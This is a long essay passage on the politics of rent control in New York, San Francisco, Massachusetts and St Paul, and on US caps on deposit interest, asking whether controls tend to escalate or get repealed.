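Mises had predicted that investors would not trust a promise to exempt new buildings. New York City broke such a promise in 1969, and the state did the same in 1974 for buildings completed since 1969. By 1997, state lawmakers took this distrust seriously enough to offer developers contracts guaranteeing fifty years without rent regulation.

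In 1971, under pressure from owners, the state tried to phase out both systems by letting landlords charge market rents once a tenant moved out voluntarily, a policy known as vacancy decontrol. According to The Real Deal's *Rent control rolled back, Brooklyn jail built and more*, this affected around 1.3 million apartments under the old controls and 400,000 stabilized ones. The state also barred the city from making its own rules stricter. Rents then rose quickly, and a committee appointed by the governor recommended ending vacancy decontrol. This failed deregulation led directly to the Emergency Tenant Protection Act of 1974, which put most of the vacated apartments under stabilization, though those in buildings with fewer than six apartments stayed deregulated.

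### The 5 percent rule

The 1974 Act allows a city to regulate rents only during a housing emergency, which it can declare when the vacancy rate is 5 percent or less. If the rate rises above 5 percent, the city must declare the emergency over. The vacancy rate is *A* / (*A* + *O*), where *A* is the number of apartments vacant and available to rent and *O* is the number occupied.

A table by the Rent Guidelines Board (2020) lists nineteen surveys between 1960 and 2017, with vacancy rates from 1.23 to 4.01 percent. The rate reached 4.54 percent in 2021, during the pandemic, then fell to 1.41 percent in 2023, the latest year with results. The Rent Guidelines Board's *2026 Housing Supply Report* (2026) counts 33,210 available apartments and 2,323,990 occupied ones in 2023. A 5 percent vacancy rate would have required about 122,000 available apartments.

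Regulation could prolong itself by encouraging tenants to stay where they are, which would keep the vacancy rate low. In 2023 the rate was 0.98 percent among stabilized apartments and 1.84 percent among market rentals. But even if stabilized apartments had the market's rate, the city would still be far below the legal threshold of 5 percent.

A second possibility is that regulation discourages building. Studies of other cities have found that rent control can shrink the supply of rental housing, but most new buildings in New York have been exempt since 1974 unless their owners accept stabilization in return for a tax break. According to the board's history, the city's two great twentieth-century building booms came while older buildings were under strict controls, and zoning, building codes and the loss of cheap land may explain why the boom of the 1920s has not recurred. Timothy Collins,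 who first wrote that history, has also testified for tenants, so he is not neutral, but the booms do show that controls on old buildings need not stop new construction.

The survey's vacancy rate also leaves out empty apartments that nobody is offering for rent. The City (2024), a local news site, reports that there were 26,310 such stabilized apartments in 2023 and about 43,000 in 2021. Counting them as available would have raised the 2023 rate only to about 2.5 percent, but in 2021 roughly 11,000 more available apartments would have pushed the rate past 5 percent. If the rent rules kept even a quarter of the 43,000 off the market, that may have kept the rules in force that year. The pandemic probably better explains many of those empty apartments, since the number fell so much within two years.

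The rule can also end regulation. Kingston, a small city on the Hudson, found a vacancy rate of 1.6 percent in its first survey and 7 percent in its second, according to The Real Deal's *Fans of Rent Control Fret as Kingston Housing Emergency Ends* (2025). The second rate was above the legal limit.

### Renewal as a bargain

Until 2019 the state's rent laws also had sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The legislature always renewed the rent laws, usually at the last minute. In 1993 it passed four short extensions before agreeing on a bill, and in 1997 a Republican Senate and a Democratic Assembly let the laws lapse for four days before renewing them. The legislature renewed them again in 2003, 2011 and 2015.

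Because the laws expired unless they were renewed, owners and their allies could ask for concessions at each renewal. In 1993 they won an exemption for vacant apartments renting for $2,000 a month or more. It applied only to apartments that reached that rent during a few months of 1993, until the City Council removed this limit in 1994. ProPublica's *The Fateful Vote That Made New York City Rents So High* describes how the city's biggest landlord group, the Rent Stabilization Association, pressed for the 1994 law. The association had gained official standing from the 1969 law, which gave it the task of writing the code for stabilized apartments.

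The 1997 renewal made the exemption easier to use. If a tenant left an apartment that rented for $1,500, the owner could add 20 percent for a new two-year lease, which brought the rent to $1,800. The owner could also add one-fortieth of the cost of any renovation to the monthly rent, so $8,000 of work raised it to $2,000, and the apartment left regulation permanently. At least 170,386 apartments left in this way between 1994 and 2019, according to the Rent Guidelines Board's *Changes to the Rent Stabilized Housing Stock in NYC in 2025* (2026).

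Tenants won small improvements in 2011 and 2015, when the legislature raised the rent at which an apartment could leave stabilization. Their main victory came in June 2019, after Democrats won the state Senate in November 2018 and so controlled both chambers and the governorship. The legislature abolished the high-rent exemption and the 20 percent increase, limited the rent increases owners could charge for renovations, and allowed any municipality in the state with a low vacancy rate to adopt stabilization. It also dropped the sunset clause, which removed the regular deadline that had given owners bargaining power.

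### Renovation costs and empty apartments

Renovation had been one of the main ways to move an apartment out of regulation. Although this was no longer possible, the 2019 law also limited the renovation spending that owners could use to raise rents to $15,000 per apartment over fifteen years. Owners say that an apartment occupied by one tenant for decades may need far more work than that, so they leave it empty.

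Estimates of how many such apartments there are differ. Brand (2026), in the Gothamist news article *57,000 rent-stabilized apartments sat empty in NYC, housing agency says*, reported a state count of 57,421 on 1 April 2025, about 8,000 more than a year earlier. This figure includes apartments in new buildings that have not yet been rented and apartments between tenants. The largest increases were in Brooklyn and Queens, which had 70 percent of the apartments newly stabilized in 2025, so new buildings may account for much of the rise. The NYC Comptroller's *Accurately Assessing and Effectively Addressing Vacancies in NYCs Rent Stabilized Housing Stock* used the 2023 survey to estimate the size of a narrower group. It found that fewer than 2,000 apartments renting for $1,500 or less were empty because their owners could not afford repairs.

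The comptroller's estimate is a better measure of the harm the 2019 limits have probably caused, although it depends on the reasons owners give and predates the latest rise in the state's count. The problem is real but small compared with the total stock of nearly a million apartments.

The state loosened the limits in 2024. *A Growing Problem*, a paper by the New York Apartment Association (NYAA), a landlords' group, notes that $30,000 of work now allows a rent increase of about $167 a month. At that rate the owner needs fifteen years to recover the cost, before interest, and the group says many apartments need more than $30,000 of work. The comptroller had recommended a cap of $25,000 that would rise with inflation, along with loans, subsidies and rental vouchers for owners in genuine hardship. The city had already started a pilot programme that paid for repairs to some of these apartments.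 In September 2026, City Limits' *New Player Enters Debate Over Vacant Rent Stabilized Apartments* reported that Jay Martin, an advocate for property owners, had founded a group to campaign on the issue.

### The rent freeze of 2026

Zohran Mamdani made a rent freeze a central promise of his successful 2025 campaign for mayor. The mayor cannot set rents but appoints the nine members of the Rent Guidelines Board, and Mamdani named six of them in February 2026. *It's official* (Burke, 2026) reports that on 25 June the board voted seven to one to freeze rents on both one-year and two-year leases. The freeze applies to leases that begin between October 2026 and September 2027. The board had previously frozen rents on one-year leases but never on two-year leases.

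Christina Smyth, one of the two members representing owners, resigned a few hours before the vote and said that the board "starts with an answer" and works backwards. Landlords sued in July. In November Judge Brendan Lantry upheld the freeze, writing that it might harm the city's property industry but that the court had no authority to overturn it (Brand, 2026, *Judge upholds NYC rent freeze, marking win for Mamdani*).

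The board could freeze rents without a new law because it has had wide discretion since 1969. Its decisions have followed the politics of the mayor who appointed it. Increases on one-year leases ranged from 0 to 1.5 percent under Bill de Blasio and averaged 3 percent under Eric Adams (Independent Budget Office, *Segments of the Rent Stabilized Housing Stock*, 2026). Ball feared that the office proposed in SB 1047 would use its discretion in this way when political pressure grew. In New York, though, a later mayor's appointees have also reversed the board's direction.

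Owners told the board that rents no longer cover their costs. One supplied accounts for a 1924 Bronx building that collected about $286,000 in 2025 and had expenses of more than $300,000, including about $100,000 in loan payments. Without those payments, the building would have made money. According to testimony on the tenants' side, such debts arose because owners borrowed heavily before 2019, expecting to move apartments out of regulation. If that is right, some of today's financial distress comes from the 1990s exemptions and their sudden repeal, as well as from the rent limits.

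Both sides expect further measures. Maksim Wynn, the remaining owners' representative, voted for the freeze but called on the city and state to help landlords with their expenses. Lappin (2026) warns in *New York Froze the Rent* that without a rescue plan the freeze could hasten the decline of ageing buildings that house more than 900,000 people. The mayor's housing plan includes looking for violations in distressed buildings and eventually transferring some of those buildings to nonprofits or other owners.

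### Scarcity and politics

The main alternative to escalation as an explanation is the housing shortage. It explains well why controls ended in 1929 and why they have lasted so long since the war. It is much less useful for explaining why the rules became stricter or looser at particular times.

| Year | Vacancy rate in a nearby survey | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1.23% (1968) | Stabilization of newer buildings | Stricter |
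| 1971 | 1.50% (1970) | Vacancy decontrol | Looser |
| 1974 | 2.77% (1975) | Most vacated apartments return to regulation | Stricter |
| 1993 | 3.44% (1993) | Exemption for high-rent vacant apartments | Looser |
| 1997 | 4.01% (1996) | 20 percent increase between tenants | Looser |
| 2019 | 3.63% (2017) | End of exemptions, limits on renovation increases | Stricter |

New York State loosened its rent rules in 1971, when very few apartments were available, and tightened them in 2019, when the vacancy rate was more than twice as high. Owners' influence and party control of Albany fit these changes better than the vacancy rate does.

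Wartime federal rent control reached cities across the country, and most gave it up in the years after the war, so the first rule did not by itself produce a lasting system. New York had a severe housing shortage and unusually many tenants. Even today 68 percent of its available housing is rental, about twice the national share, and politicians there have strong reasons to listen to tenants regardless of existing law.

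Regulation has probably strengthened the tenants' movement by giving a large group a legal benefit to defend and an annual decision to organise around. The movement predates regulation, as thousands of households joined rent strikes in 1904 and 1908. The Rent Guidelines Board (2026) reports hearing from about 292 tenants and tenant representatives in 2026, and from 32 owners and owner representatives. Many of the tenants wanted the board to go further than in previous years, so they were not only defending what they had. Yet the number of regulated apartments has fallen since 1962, when the old controls alone covered 1.8 million. Today about a million are stabilized, and around 24,000 remain under the old controls.

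The best evidence that one rule caused another comes from the renovation rules. Owners used renovations to take apartments out of regulation. Tenant groups campaigned against this loophole, and the legislature closed it in 2019. The new limits left some apartments empty, so the state relaxed them in 2024. In Mises's example of milk price controls, officials never consider relaxing the controls. Subsidies for buildings that the rent limits have left short of money would be closer to what he predicted.

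## San Francisco, Massachusetts and St Paul: rent controls patched, repealed and loosened

In New York, tenants and owners took turns rewriting the rent laws, but nobody abolished them. Rent control elsewhere also led landlords to take apartments off the rental market or builders to stay away, but the political response varied. San Francisco extended its controls and tried to stop landlords from leaving the rental market. Massachusetts voters banned rent control statewide in 1994. St Paul, Minnesota, adopted an unusually strict cap in 2021 and had permanently exempted newer buildings by 2025.

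### San Francisco's small buildings

San Francisco passed its first rent law in 1979. Inflation was high, and a year earlier California's voters had approved Proposition 13, which limited the annual rise in owners' property taxes. Tenants felt entitled to a similar limit on their rents, according to *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2018). The city capped rent increases at 7 percent a year in existing buildings and exempted later ones to avoid discouraging construction. It lowered the cap to 4 percent in 1984 and to 60 percent of inflation in 1992.

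The law also exempted owner-occupied buildings with four apartments or fewer, because the city thought their landlords cared less about profit than large companies did. Buildings of this size made up about 44 percent of the city's rental housing in 1990. Companies increasingly bought them and sold a small share of each to somebody who lived there, which was enough to qualify for the exemption. Campaigners cited this workaround when arguing against the exemption, and the city's voters narrowly chose to end it in November 1994.

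This is good evidence of one rule leading to another, since the exemption existed only because of the 1979 law and the campaigners cited abuse of the exemption. But tenants in small buildings stood to gain from rent control whoever owned the building, so many of them would probably have voted for it anyway.

The vote gave economists an unusually good test of rent control, because a building's age decided whether the new rule applied. A small building from 1978 came under control, and a similar one from 1982 on the same street did not. Diamond and colleagues used address records to follow people who were renting in small buildings at the end of 1993, wherever they later moved. They compared tenants of buildings from 1900–1979 with tenants of buildings from 1980–1990, within the same postal district and among people who had moved in during the same year. If *T* is the average outcome for the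 first group and *C* for the second, the estimated effect of rent control is

(*T* after − *T* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the dot-com boom.

Between 2000 and 2004, about 18 percent of the tenants without rent control still lived at their 1993 address. Rent control raised this share by 3.5 percentage points, or almost a fifth. It also made tenants 4.5 points more likely to remain somewhere in San Francisco, so many of those who stayed in their apartments would otherwise have left the city. The effect was strongest among older tenants and those who had lived in their apartments for several years.

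Some landlords removed their apartments from rent control. The newly controlled buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or tenancies in common, in which several households jointly own a building and each lives in one apartment. Other owners demolished their buildings and put up new ones, which were exempt. Between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, the number of renters in the affected buildings fell by about 15 percent, and the number in apartments still under rent control fell by about 25 percent. In the districts where house prices rose fastest, some tenants became less likely to stay than similar tenants without rent control, which suggests that landlords evicted them or paid them to leave.

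In their working paper, Diamond and colleagues estimate that the lost rental housing raised rents across the city by 5.1 percent. This figure is less certain than the 15 percent because it comes from a model of how people choose where to live. In the published article, they say only that the loss "likely" raised rents. In a summary of the research, they estimate that the higher rents cost tenants $2.9 billion, of which people who had not yet moved to San Francisco would pay 42 percent. The city's existing residents, who unlike these future residents could vote in 1994, still gained overall.

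### Trying to stop landlords from leaving

From the early 1980s, long before the 1994 vote, San Francisco limited most condominium conversions to 200 apartments a year, allotted by lottery. Owners could get around the limit through tenancies in common, in which they owned a building jointly without legally dividing it. The city banned the agreements that gave each owner an apartment, but a state appeals court struck down the ban in 2004. In 2013 the city suspended the lottery for at least ten years, after letting many of the owners already waiting convert for a fee.

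San Francisco also added a series of rules on evictions. The city lets landlords raise the rent to the market level when a tenant leaves, which gives them a strong reason to replace long-term tenants. Owners can legally evict a tenant to move in themselves, but in 1998 voters made this harder. Landlords can also pay tenants to leave, and in 2014 the city began requiring them to tell tenants their rights first and to register the payments.

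This is the closest rent control comes to Mises's story about milk, in which farmers switch to making butter and the government responds with more controls. The rules on owner move-ins and payments to tenants mostly make sense as repairs to rent control. The conversion lottery is a weaker example because it was in place a decade before the 1994 extension, so it cannot have been a response to the exits that Diamond and her co-authors measured. Conversions also displace tenants where rents are uncontrolled, and some cities without rent control limit them.

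San Francisco could not close every way out of rent control, because California's legislature had intervened on the landlords' side. Santa Monica, near Los Angeles, required landlords to get a permit before demolishing controlled apartments, and the California Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1984. A year later the legislature passed the Ellis Act, which guarantees landlords the right to leave the rental business altogether and evict their tenants when they do. Landlords in San Francisco have used it ever since.

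### California's limits on its cities

The legislature went further in 1995 with the Costa-Hawkins Act, which bars cities from controlling rents in newer buildings and requires them to let rents return to the market level between tenants. It also froze cities' existing exemptions for new construction, so San Francisco cannot extend control to buildings from the 1980s. This is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower ones from making their own rules. Some members of Congress want to use it against state AI laws. Diamond and colleagues observe that San Francisco's rent control has been stable since then and suggest that the state law may be why.

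Tenant groups asked California's voters to remove or weaken these limits in 2018, 2020 and 2024, and about 60 percent voted no each time. Over the same period, Californians accepted a milder statewide rule. Since 2020, it has capped annual rent increases for most older rental housing at 5 percent plus inflation, with a maximum of 10 percent. In *Third Generation Rent Control*, Gabriel and Sayantani (2026) found no detectable loss of rental apartments through conversion in San Diego under the state cap. A cap that rarely restricts rents gives landlords little reason to leave the rental market, but it also saves tenants less.

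Voters in individual cities have been friendlier to rent control. *The Redistribution of Housing Wealth Caused by Rent Control* (Ahern and Giacoletti, 2024) lists US rent control measures from 2017 to 2022. Eight of the eleven local ballot measures passed, while both statewide ones, in California, failed. The contrast is large, but it exaggerates the difference between local and state opinion because campaigners choose cities where they expect to win.

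In one place on the same list, Portland, Maine, a cap quickly became stricter. The city limited rent increases to the rate of inflation in 2020, and two years later its voters lowered the limit to 70 percent of inflation. The first measure may have helped tenants organise and encouraged them to campaign again. But prices were also rising much faster in 2022 than in 2020, and a cap tied to inflation protects tenants least when inflation is high.

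### Why Massachusetts abolished rent control

In 1970 Massachusetts allowed its larger cities and towns to control rents. Several did, but by 1994 only Boston, Brookline and Cambridge still had controls. Owners in Cambridge, like those in San Francisco, responded by converting apartments into condominiums. In 1979 Cambridge began to require a permit to take a controlled apartment off the rental market. Under this rule, people who bought a condominium in a controlled building might have no right to live in it.

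The permits kept apartments in the rental market, but they also angered people who owned only one or two homes. Some of these owners formed the Small Property Owners Association. After failing to change the rules in Cambridge, they and their allies took the question to a statewide vote, in which most voters lived in places without rent control. In November 1994 about 51 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on rent control, although a clear majority in Cambridge voted against the ban.

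This is a clear example of negative feedback. A group that existed because of the rules got rid of them by moving the decision to an electorate in which tenants of controlled apartments were a small minority.

*Housing Market Spillovers* (Autor, Palmer and Pathak, 2014) compared property values in Cambridge before and after rent control ended there. Formerly controlled homes rose in value, but so did nearby homes that had never been controlled. The 2012 version of the study estimated that ending rent control added about $1.8 billion to the value of Cambridge's residential property between 1994 and 2004, nearly a quarter of the total growth. More than half of this gain went to homes that had never been controlled. Renovation and new building explain only a small part of the gain, so a change in who lived in these neighbourhoods may explain much of the rest.

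Part of the owners' gain from rising property values comes from higher rents that tenants pay, so the increase is not all a net benefit. But the result shows that rent control had been costing homeowners money even when it did not regulate their homes. Few of them can have known this when they voted in 1994, since the estimate came almost two decades later. The complaints voters heard came mostly from landlords and condominium owners, who knew what the rules cost them.

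### The attempt to bring it back in 2026

The ban has lasted more than thirty years. Boston asked the legislature for permission to cap rent increases at inflation plus 6 percent, with a maximum of 10 percent, and neighbouring Somerville asked for a tighter limit. Both requests died in committee, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Mass. high court strikes rent control question from ballot* (2026). In 2020 the state's House of Representatives voted down a proposal to let towns set their own limits.

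Tenant groups then wrote a much stricter measure for the November 2026 ballot. It would have limited annual rent increases to inflation or 5 percent, whichever was lower, in all 351 of the state's cities and towns. It would have exempted owner-occupied buildings with four or fewer apartments, and new buildings for their first ten years. Boston's mayor, Michelle Wu, preferred to let each city choose but eventually supported the measure as the best chance available. The state's refusal to allow mild local caps probably helped produce this demand for a strict statewide one. The state constitution also made it harder to propose a more limited measure, because it forbids ballot initiatives that apply only to particular towns.

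Early polls showed voters leaning towards the cap, according to The Real Deal's *Rent control measure slashed from Massachusetts ballot* (2026). Some real estate groups that had long opposed rent control began negotiating a looser version that cities could choose to adopt, and the governor hosted some of the talks. The talks were still going on when the state's highest court removed the measure from the ballot on 23 June 2026.

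The court objected to an exemption in the measure, not to rent control itself. The measure exempted housing in facilities that operate solely for educational, religious or non-profit purposes, and the Massachusetts constitution bars initiatives that relate to religion. Writing for the court in *Cella v. Attorney General*, Gaziano (2026) said that officials would have had to decide whether a facility was religious before enforcing the cap. The campaign said it could easily fix the wording, but the law firm Sherin and Lodgen (2026) gives the next statewide election, in 2028, as the earliest date for another vote. Without the threat of a vote, CommonWealth Beacon notes, the real estate groups have little reason to accept any form of rent control.

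### St Paul's 3 percent cap

Minnesota banned local rent control in 1984 but let cities adopt it if voters approved it at a general election. Activists in St Paul used this exception in November 2021. Their measure, which limited rent increases to 3 percent a year, passed with 53 percent of the vote. About 58,500 of the city's roughly 210,000 voting-age citizens voted.

St Paul's 3 percent cap was stricter than almost any other in the country. It covered new buildings as well as old ones, stayed in force when a tenant left, and did not rise with inflation. If inflation runs at 5 percent for ten years, a rent that rises by 3 percent a year falls to about 82.5 percent of its original value in real terms. A city council would probably have heard from builders and exempted new buildings before voting, but voters could only accept or reject the ballot measure as written. Minnesota's requirement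 that voters approve rent control may therefore have made the result more extreme.

Developers withdrew permit applications and investors abandoned projects before the cap took effect in May 2022, Reason reported, and state legislators tried to repeal the measure. City officials soon began to weaken it. Rules issued in April 2022 let landlords raise rents by more than 3 percent if necessary to keep their income at its 2019 level, adjusted for inflation. Landlords could approve their own increases of up to 8 percent, subject to a possible audit, and ask the city for up to 15 percent.

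By September 2022 housing starts were 30 percent below the average of the previous four years, according to The Real Deal's *St. Paul strikes down key rent control protections* (2022). That month the council voted five to two to exempt new buildings for twenty years and to allow larger increases after a tenant moved out. FOX 9's *Rent control ordinance amendments approved by St. Paul City Council* gives the limit on those increases as 8 percent plus inflation.

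Loosening the cap in this way gave landlords a reason to get rid of tenants. The council therefore allowed the larger increase only if the previous tenancy had ended for an approved reason, and in the same package it restored the limits on evictions that it had adopted and then withdrawn in 2021 after losing in court.

The twenty-year exemption did not bring builders back. St Paul gained 821 market-rate rental apartments in 2023 and 112 in 2024, according to city figures in The Mac Weekly's *St. Paul talks rent control again* (2025). In May 2025 the council voted four to three to permanently exempt every building built in 2005 or later. The sponsors also proposed new protections for tenants.

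The cap probably did not cause most of the later slump. Construction costs and interest rates were high everywhere, and Axios' *St. Paul won't change rent control ordinance this year* (2024) described the cause as unclear. Minneapolis, just across the Mississippi, never adopted a cap, but MassLandlords' *St Paul, Minn., Tried Rent Control; Here’s What Happened* reports that permits for apartment buildings there later fell to St Paul's level. MassLandlords, a landlords' association, suggests that builders in Minneapolis feared a future cap, since voters there had given the city the power to adopt one. High interest rates explain the fall at least as well. The withdrawals in the first weeks after the vote are much better evidence against St Paul's cap than the low figures for 2024.

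Saura Jost, the council member who led the 2025 change, agreed that rent control was not the only cause, but she told Twin Cities Business (*St. Paul's Rent Control Relaxed In Response to Development Downturn*) that the ordinance was "the only thing that we can do anything about". Like the officials in Mises's story, Jost's council responded to a shortage by changing the rules within its power, but it chose to loosen them.

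### The price of a cap

Ahern and Giacoletti estimated how the original vote affected property values in St Paul. They compared about 17,000 sales in the city with more than 150,000 in the surrounding counties, excluding Minneapolis because it had voted on rent control and policing on the same day. Over the nine months after the vote, values in St Paul fell by 4.4 to 5.8 percent relative to those nearby (their first estimate, in 2022, was 6 to 7 percent). Rental properties lost a further 7 to 8 percent compared with similar owner-occupied ones. The city was already weakening the cap during these months, so the original terms would probably have lowered values more if buyers had expected them to last.

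Part of an owner's loss goes to tenants as lower rent. The rest comes from worse maintenance and effects on the neighbourhood. Homeowners bore the largest share of the total loss, even though most of them had nothing to rent out. Tenants with incomes below $22,500 gained about $2,700, while those with incomes above $90,000 gained about $15,600, because a uniform cap saves tenants the most where rents would have risen fastest. Both figures assume that tenants gain what landlords lose, which is less certain than the fall in property values.

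The problems seen in San Francisco and St Paul, which are among the best-studied cases, are common. Kholodilin's *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024) reviews evidence from many countries, and California YIMBY's *A Comprehensive Study of Rent Control* (2024) counts 112 studies in it. Rent control usually lowers rents in the apartments it covers. The National Association of Home Builders' *New Review Spotlights the Unintended Consequences of Rent Control* (2024) lists the side effects Kholodilin found, including less housing, higher rents in uncontrolled apartments, lower quality in controlled ones and tenants who move less often. The association has an interest in these conclusions, but Diamond and her co-authors found most of the same effects.

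From the 112 studies, *A visual essay in housing economics* reports average rents 9.4 percent lower in controlled apartments and 4.8 percent higher in uncontrolled ones nearby. San Francisco's 5.1 percent is close to the average for uncontrolled apartments. There is less evidence on supply. *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research* (2024), from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, counts only 16 studies of the supply of rental housing. The averages also don't distinguish a cap like St Paul's from one like California's.

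### Why the responses differed

Rent control had common side effects, but San Francisco patched its rules, Massachusetts repealed them and St Paul loosened them. The level of government that made the decision explains part of the difference. Tenants of controlled apartments are concentrated in a few cities and can win elections there, as they did in San Francisco in 1994, but they are a small minority in a statewide vote. Massachusetts abolished rent control in a statewide vote, although Cambridge voted to keep it, and California's voters have refused three times to give cities more power over rents. State decisions do not always favour landlords, since New York extended rent control in 2019 and California did so with its mild cap.

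In St Paul, the speed of the damage probably mattered most. Developers announced within weeks that they were leaving, and anyone could compare the permit figures with those from earlier years. The council responded within a year. San Francisco's losses built up over more than a decade as individual buildings left the rental market, and economists needed address records for much of the city's adult population to measure them. By then, many of the tenants who had gained from the 1994 vote had moved out.

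But the harm in Cambridge was also slow and hard to see, and rent control there ended completely. One possible reason is that Cambridge made it harder for owners to leave rent control. A San Francisco landlord who disliked the 1994 extension could often sell the apartments to people who wanted to live in them, sometimes at a good profit, and then had no reason to keep fighting rent control. In Cambridge the permit rule kept many owners in a system they hated, and they organised against it. If this is right, making a rule harder to escape can make it both more effective and more likely to be repealed. Three cases are too few to establish this, and the Cambridge owners might have lost if about 2 percent of the state's voters had changed their minds.

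## US limits on deposit interest: two decades of workarounds, then abolition

From 1933 the United States limited the interest banks could pay depositors. Because the limits were national, nobody could avoid them by moving to another town. Once market interest rates rose above the limits, banks and savers spent years finding ways around them. Regulators extended some limits and abandoned others, until Congress abolished nearly all of them in the 1980s.

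### Why Congress capped interest

The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, the cheque accounts from which customers can withdraw money at any time. It also required the Federal Reserve to cap interest rates on savings accounts and fixed-term deposits, which the Fed did through Regulation Q. Many officials believed that banks in the 1920s had competed too hard for deposits and had bought risky investments to cover the interest they promised. Congress was also introducing deposit insurance, and some people feared that banks would gamble with insured money.

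The ban on interest for cheque accounts was also meant to keep bank money out of stock speculation. Small country banks kept spare cash in large city banks, and Senator Carter Glass complained that interest payments drew this money into "the maelstrom of stock gambling". Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) notes that historians now doubt whether interest was the right target. Restrictions on opening branches, for example, had left most banks undiversified and dependent on big-city banks.

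For about thirty years the caps on savings accounts hardly mattered. In 1936 Treasury bills, short-term loans to the government, generally paid less than 0.25 percent, while banks could pay up to 2.5 percent on savings. In 1955 bills paid 1.75 percent and the cap was still 2.5 percent. By 1966 bills paid nearly 5 percent, and rates kept rising until the early 1980s.

Suppose a saver has $1,000 in an account capped at 5 percent while Treasury bills pay 12 percent and prices rise by 10 percent a year. After five years the account holds $1,276, while the same money in bills would have grown to $1,762. Adjusted for inflation, the account is worth 1,000 × (1.05 / 1.10)^5, or about $792, and the bills about $1,094. The saver has lost about a fifth of the money's buying power. Inflation and the cap together caused this loss, since the rate on bills more than kept up with prices.

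### Workarounds and responses

The simplest workaround was to pay depositors in something other than interest. Banks processed cheques below cost and gave new customers toasters and umbrellas.

Gifts such as toasters were not enough for companies and rich depositors. Large banks raised money from them through certificates of deposit, which are large fixed-term deposits, but these depositors left whenever market rates rose above the cap. Banks then turned to sources of money that Regulation Q mostly did not cover, including Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits held abroad. Deposits fell from nearly 86 percent of commercial banks' total assets in 1950 to about 76 percent in 1978.

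The Fed kept raising the caps to keep up with market rates, and one increase led to a broader rule. In late 1965 it raised the maximum interest rate commercial banks could pay, and large banks used the higher cap to attract deposits from savings and loan associations. These associations and the savings banks, together known as thrifts, specialised in home loans and had no federal cap on what they paid. When they lost deposits, mortgages became hard to get. In September 1966 Congress extended the caps to thrifts, but set theirs slightly higher than the banks' to encourage savers to keep their money in institutions that financed housing.

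The extension resembles the spread of controls in Mises's milk story, and it also gave the thrifts a privilege to defend. But the trouble in 1966 began when the Fed loosened a cap, and rising interest rates would have hurt the thrifts anyway because most of their money was in old, low-rate mortgages.

Between 1970 and 1973 regulators removed the caps on large certificates of deposit but kept them on small savings. They expected large depositors to find other investments if banks could not pay the market rate, and thought small savers had fewer choices. Some savings banks gave small savers a little more by inventing the NOW account, which paid interest and let customers write something very like a cheque.

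Money market funds were a bigger threat to the caps. The first opened in 1972. A fund pools small investments and buys Treasury bills, short-term company debt and large certificates of deposit, then passes on the interest after taking a fee. It aims to keep each share worth $1 so that investors can treat it like a bank account, and from 1974 some funds let them write cheques. Kane points out in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* that lifting the caps on large certificates of deposit helped these funds grow. The funds collected money that small savers might have put in local banks and thrifts, and lent it to large banks at rates the savers could not get for themselves.

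Yearly figures from FRED's *Money Market Funds; Total Financial Assets, Level*, a Federal Reserve data series, show how quickly the money moved:

| End of year | Money market fund assets ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 3.9 |
| 1978 | 10.8 |
| 1979 | 45.2 |
| 1980 | 76.4 |
| 1981 | 186.3 |
| 1982 | 219.9 |
| 1983 | 179.5 |

Officials did not cap what money funds could pay, so they did not always respond to a workaround by extending the rule. Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) describes several occasions when they could have restricted the funds and mostly did not. In 1979 the Justice Department declined to treat funds that offered cheques as illegal banks. In 1980 a Fed governor told Congress that the Fed would rather phase out the caps on banks than impose them on funds. That March, however, the Fed made funds deposit 15 percent of any growth in their assets with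 it, at no interest, as part of a programme against inflation. Fund assets still grew by about a quarter between the end of March and the end of June, and the Fed dropped the requirement in July. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, asked for a permanent reserve requirement in 1981, but Congress refused.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

In 1977 the American economist Edward Kane developed a theory of such sequences, which he called the regulatory dialectic after the philosopher Hegel's idea that a thesis provokes its opposite and the conflict produces something new. In this theory, regulators impose a rule, the firms it burdens find a legal way around it, and regulators change the rule. Firms then try to get around the new version. Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes this as a game with no resting point.

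Mises expected officials to end up controlling every price, whereas Kane expected them to fall behind, because firms avoid rules quickly and creatively while regulators respond slowly. The gap widens when technology and markets are changing fast, and Kane (1981) concluded in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* that traditional banking rules could then be overwhelmed. A rule can therefore stop working long before anyone repeals it, a possibility missing from the milk story.

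Kane also considered rivalry between government agencies, whose budgets and political standing tend to grow with the businesses they oversee. Agencies therefore protect those businesses from other regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulated money funds, opposed bank regulators' attempts to gain power over the funds. A workaround also becomes harder to ban as it gets more popular. Kane compared this to a squatter's right, because authorities are reluctant to take away something many people already use.

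The theory does not predict whether the next rule will be stricter or looser, so a run of stricter rules and a repeal both fit it. Its one testable prediction is that the firms a rule costs the most will do the most to avoid it.

### Why Congress chose removal

In the early 1970s a commission appointed by President Nixon recommended gradually lifting the caps on savings and fixed-term deposits. Large banks supported repeal because they were losing deposits to the markets. Small banks and thrifts were more likely to oppose it because the caps kept their costs down. Estate agents, builders and labour groups sided with the thrifts because they wanted cheap mortgages. Bank regulators wanted repeal, but thrift regulators did not.

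Small savers' losses broke this deadlock. A large depositor could earn the market rate, while a pensioner with a savings account could not. This gap had always cost small savers money, but the amount was small until inflation rose. Senator William Proxmire called it "discrimination against small savers" in 1979, and President Carter called for repeal that May. Groups representing consumers and retired people also supported repeal.

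In 1980 Congress passed the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act, which phased out the caps on savings and fixed-term deposits by 1986 and let households across the country open NOW accounts. Despite its title, the Act also extended reserve requirements to all banks and thrifts, which Kenneth Scott, a law professor at Stanford, called in 1981 the most sweeping expansion of federal regulation in that area since 1913.

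The phase-out was too slow for savers, who could get far higher rates from money market funds. The Garn-St Germain Act of October 1982 therefore created a new kind of bank account that could pay market rates immediately. It also let thrifts make other kinds of loans besides mortgages. The ban on paying interest on business cheque accounts lasted until 2011.

Kane warned against treating the end of the interest caps as typical. He wrote that the federal government had abandoned few other financial regulations.

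### The savings and loan collapse

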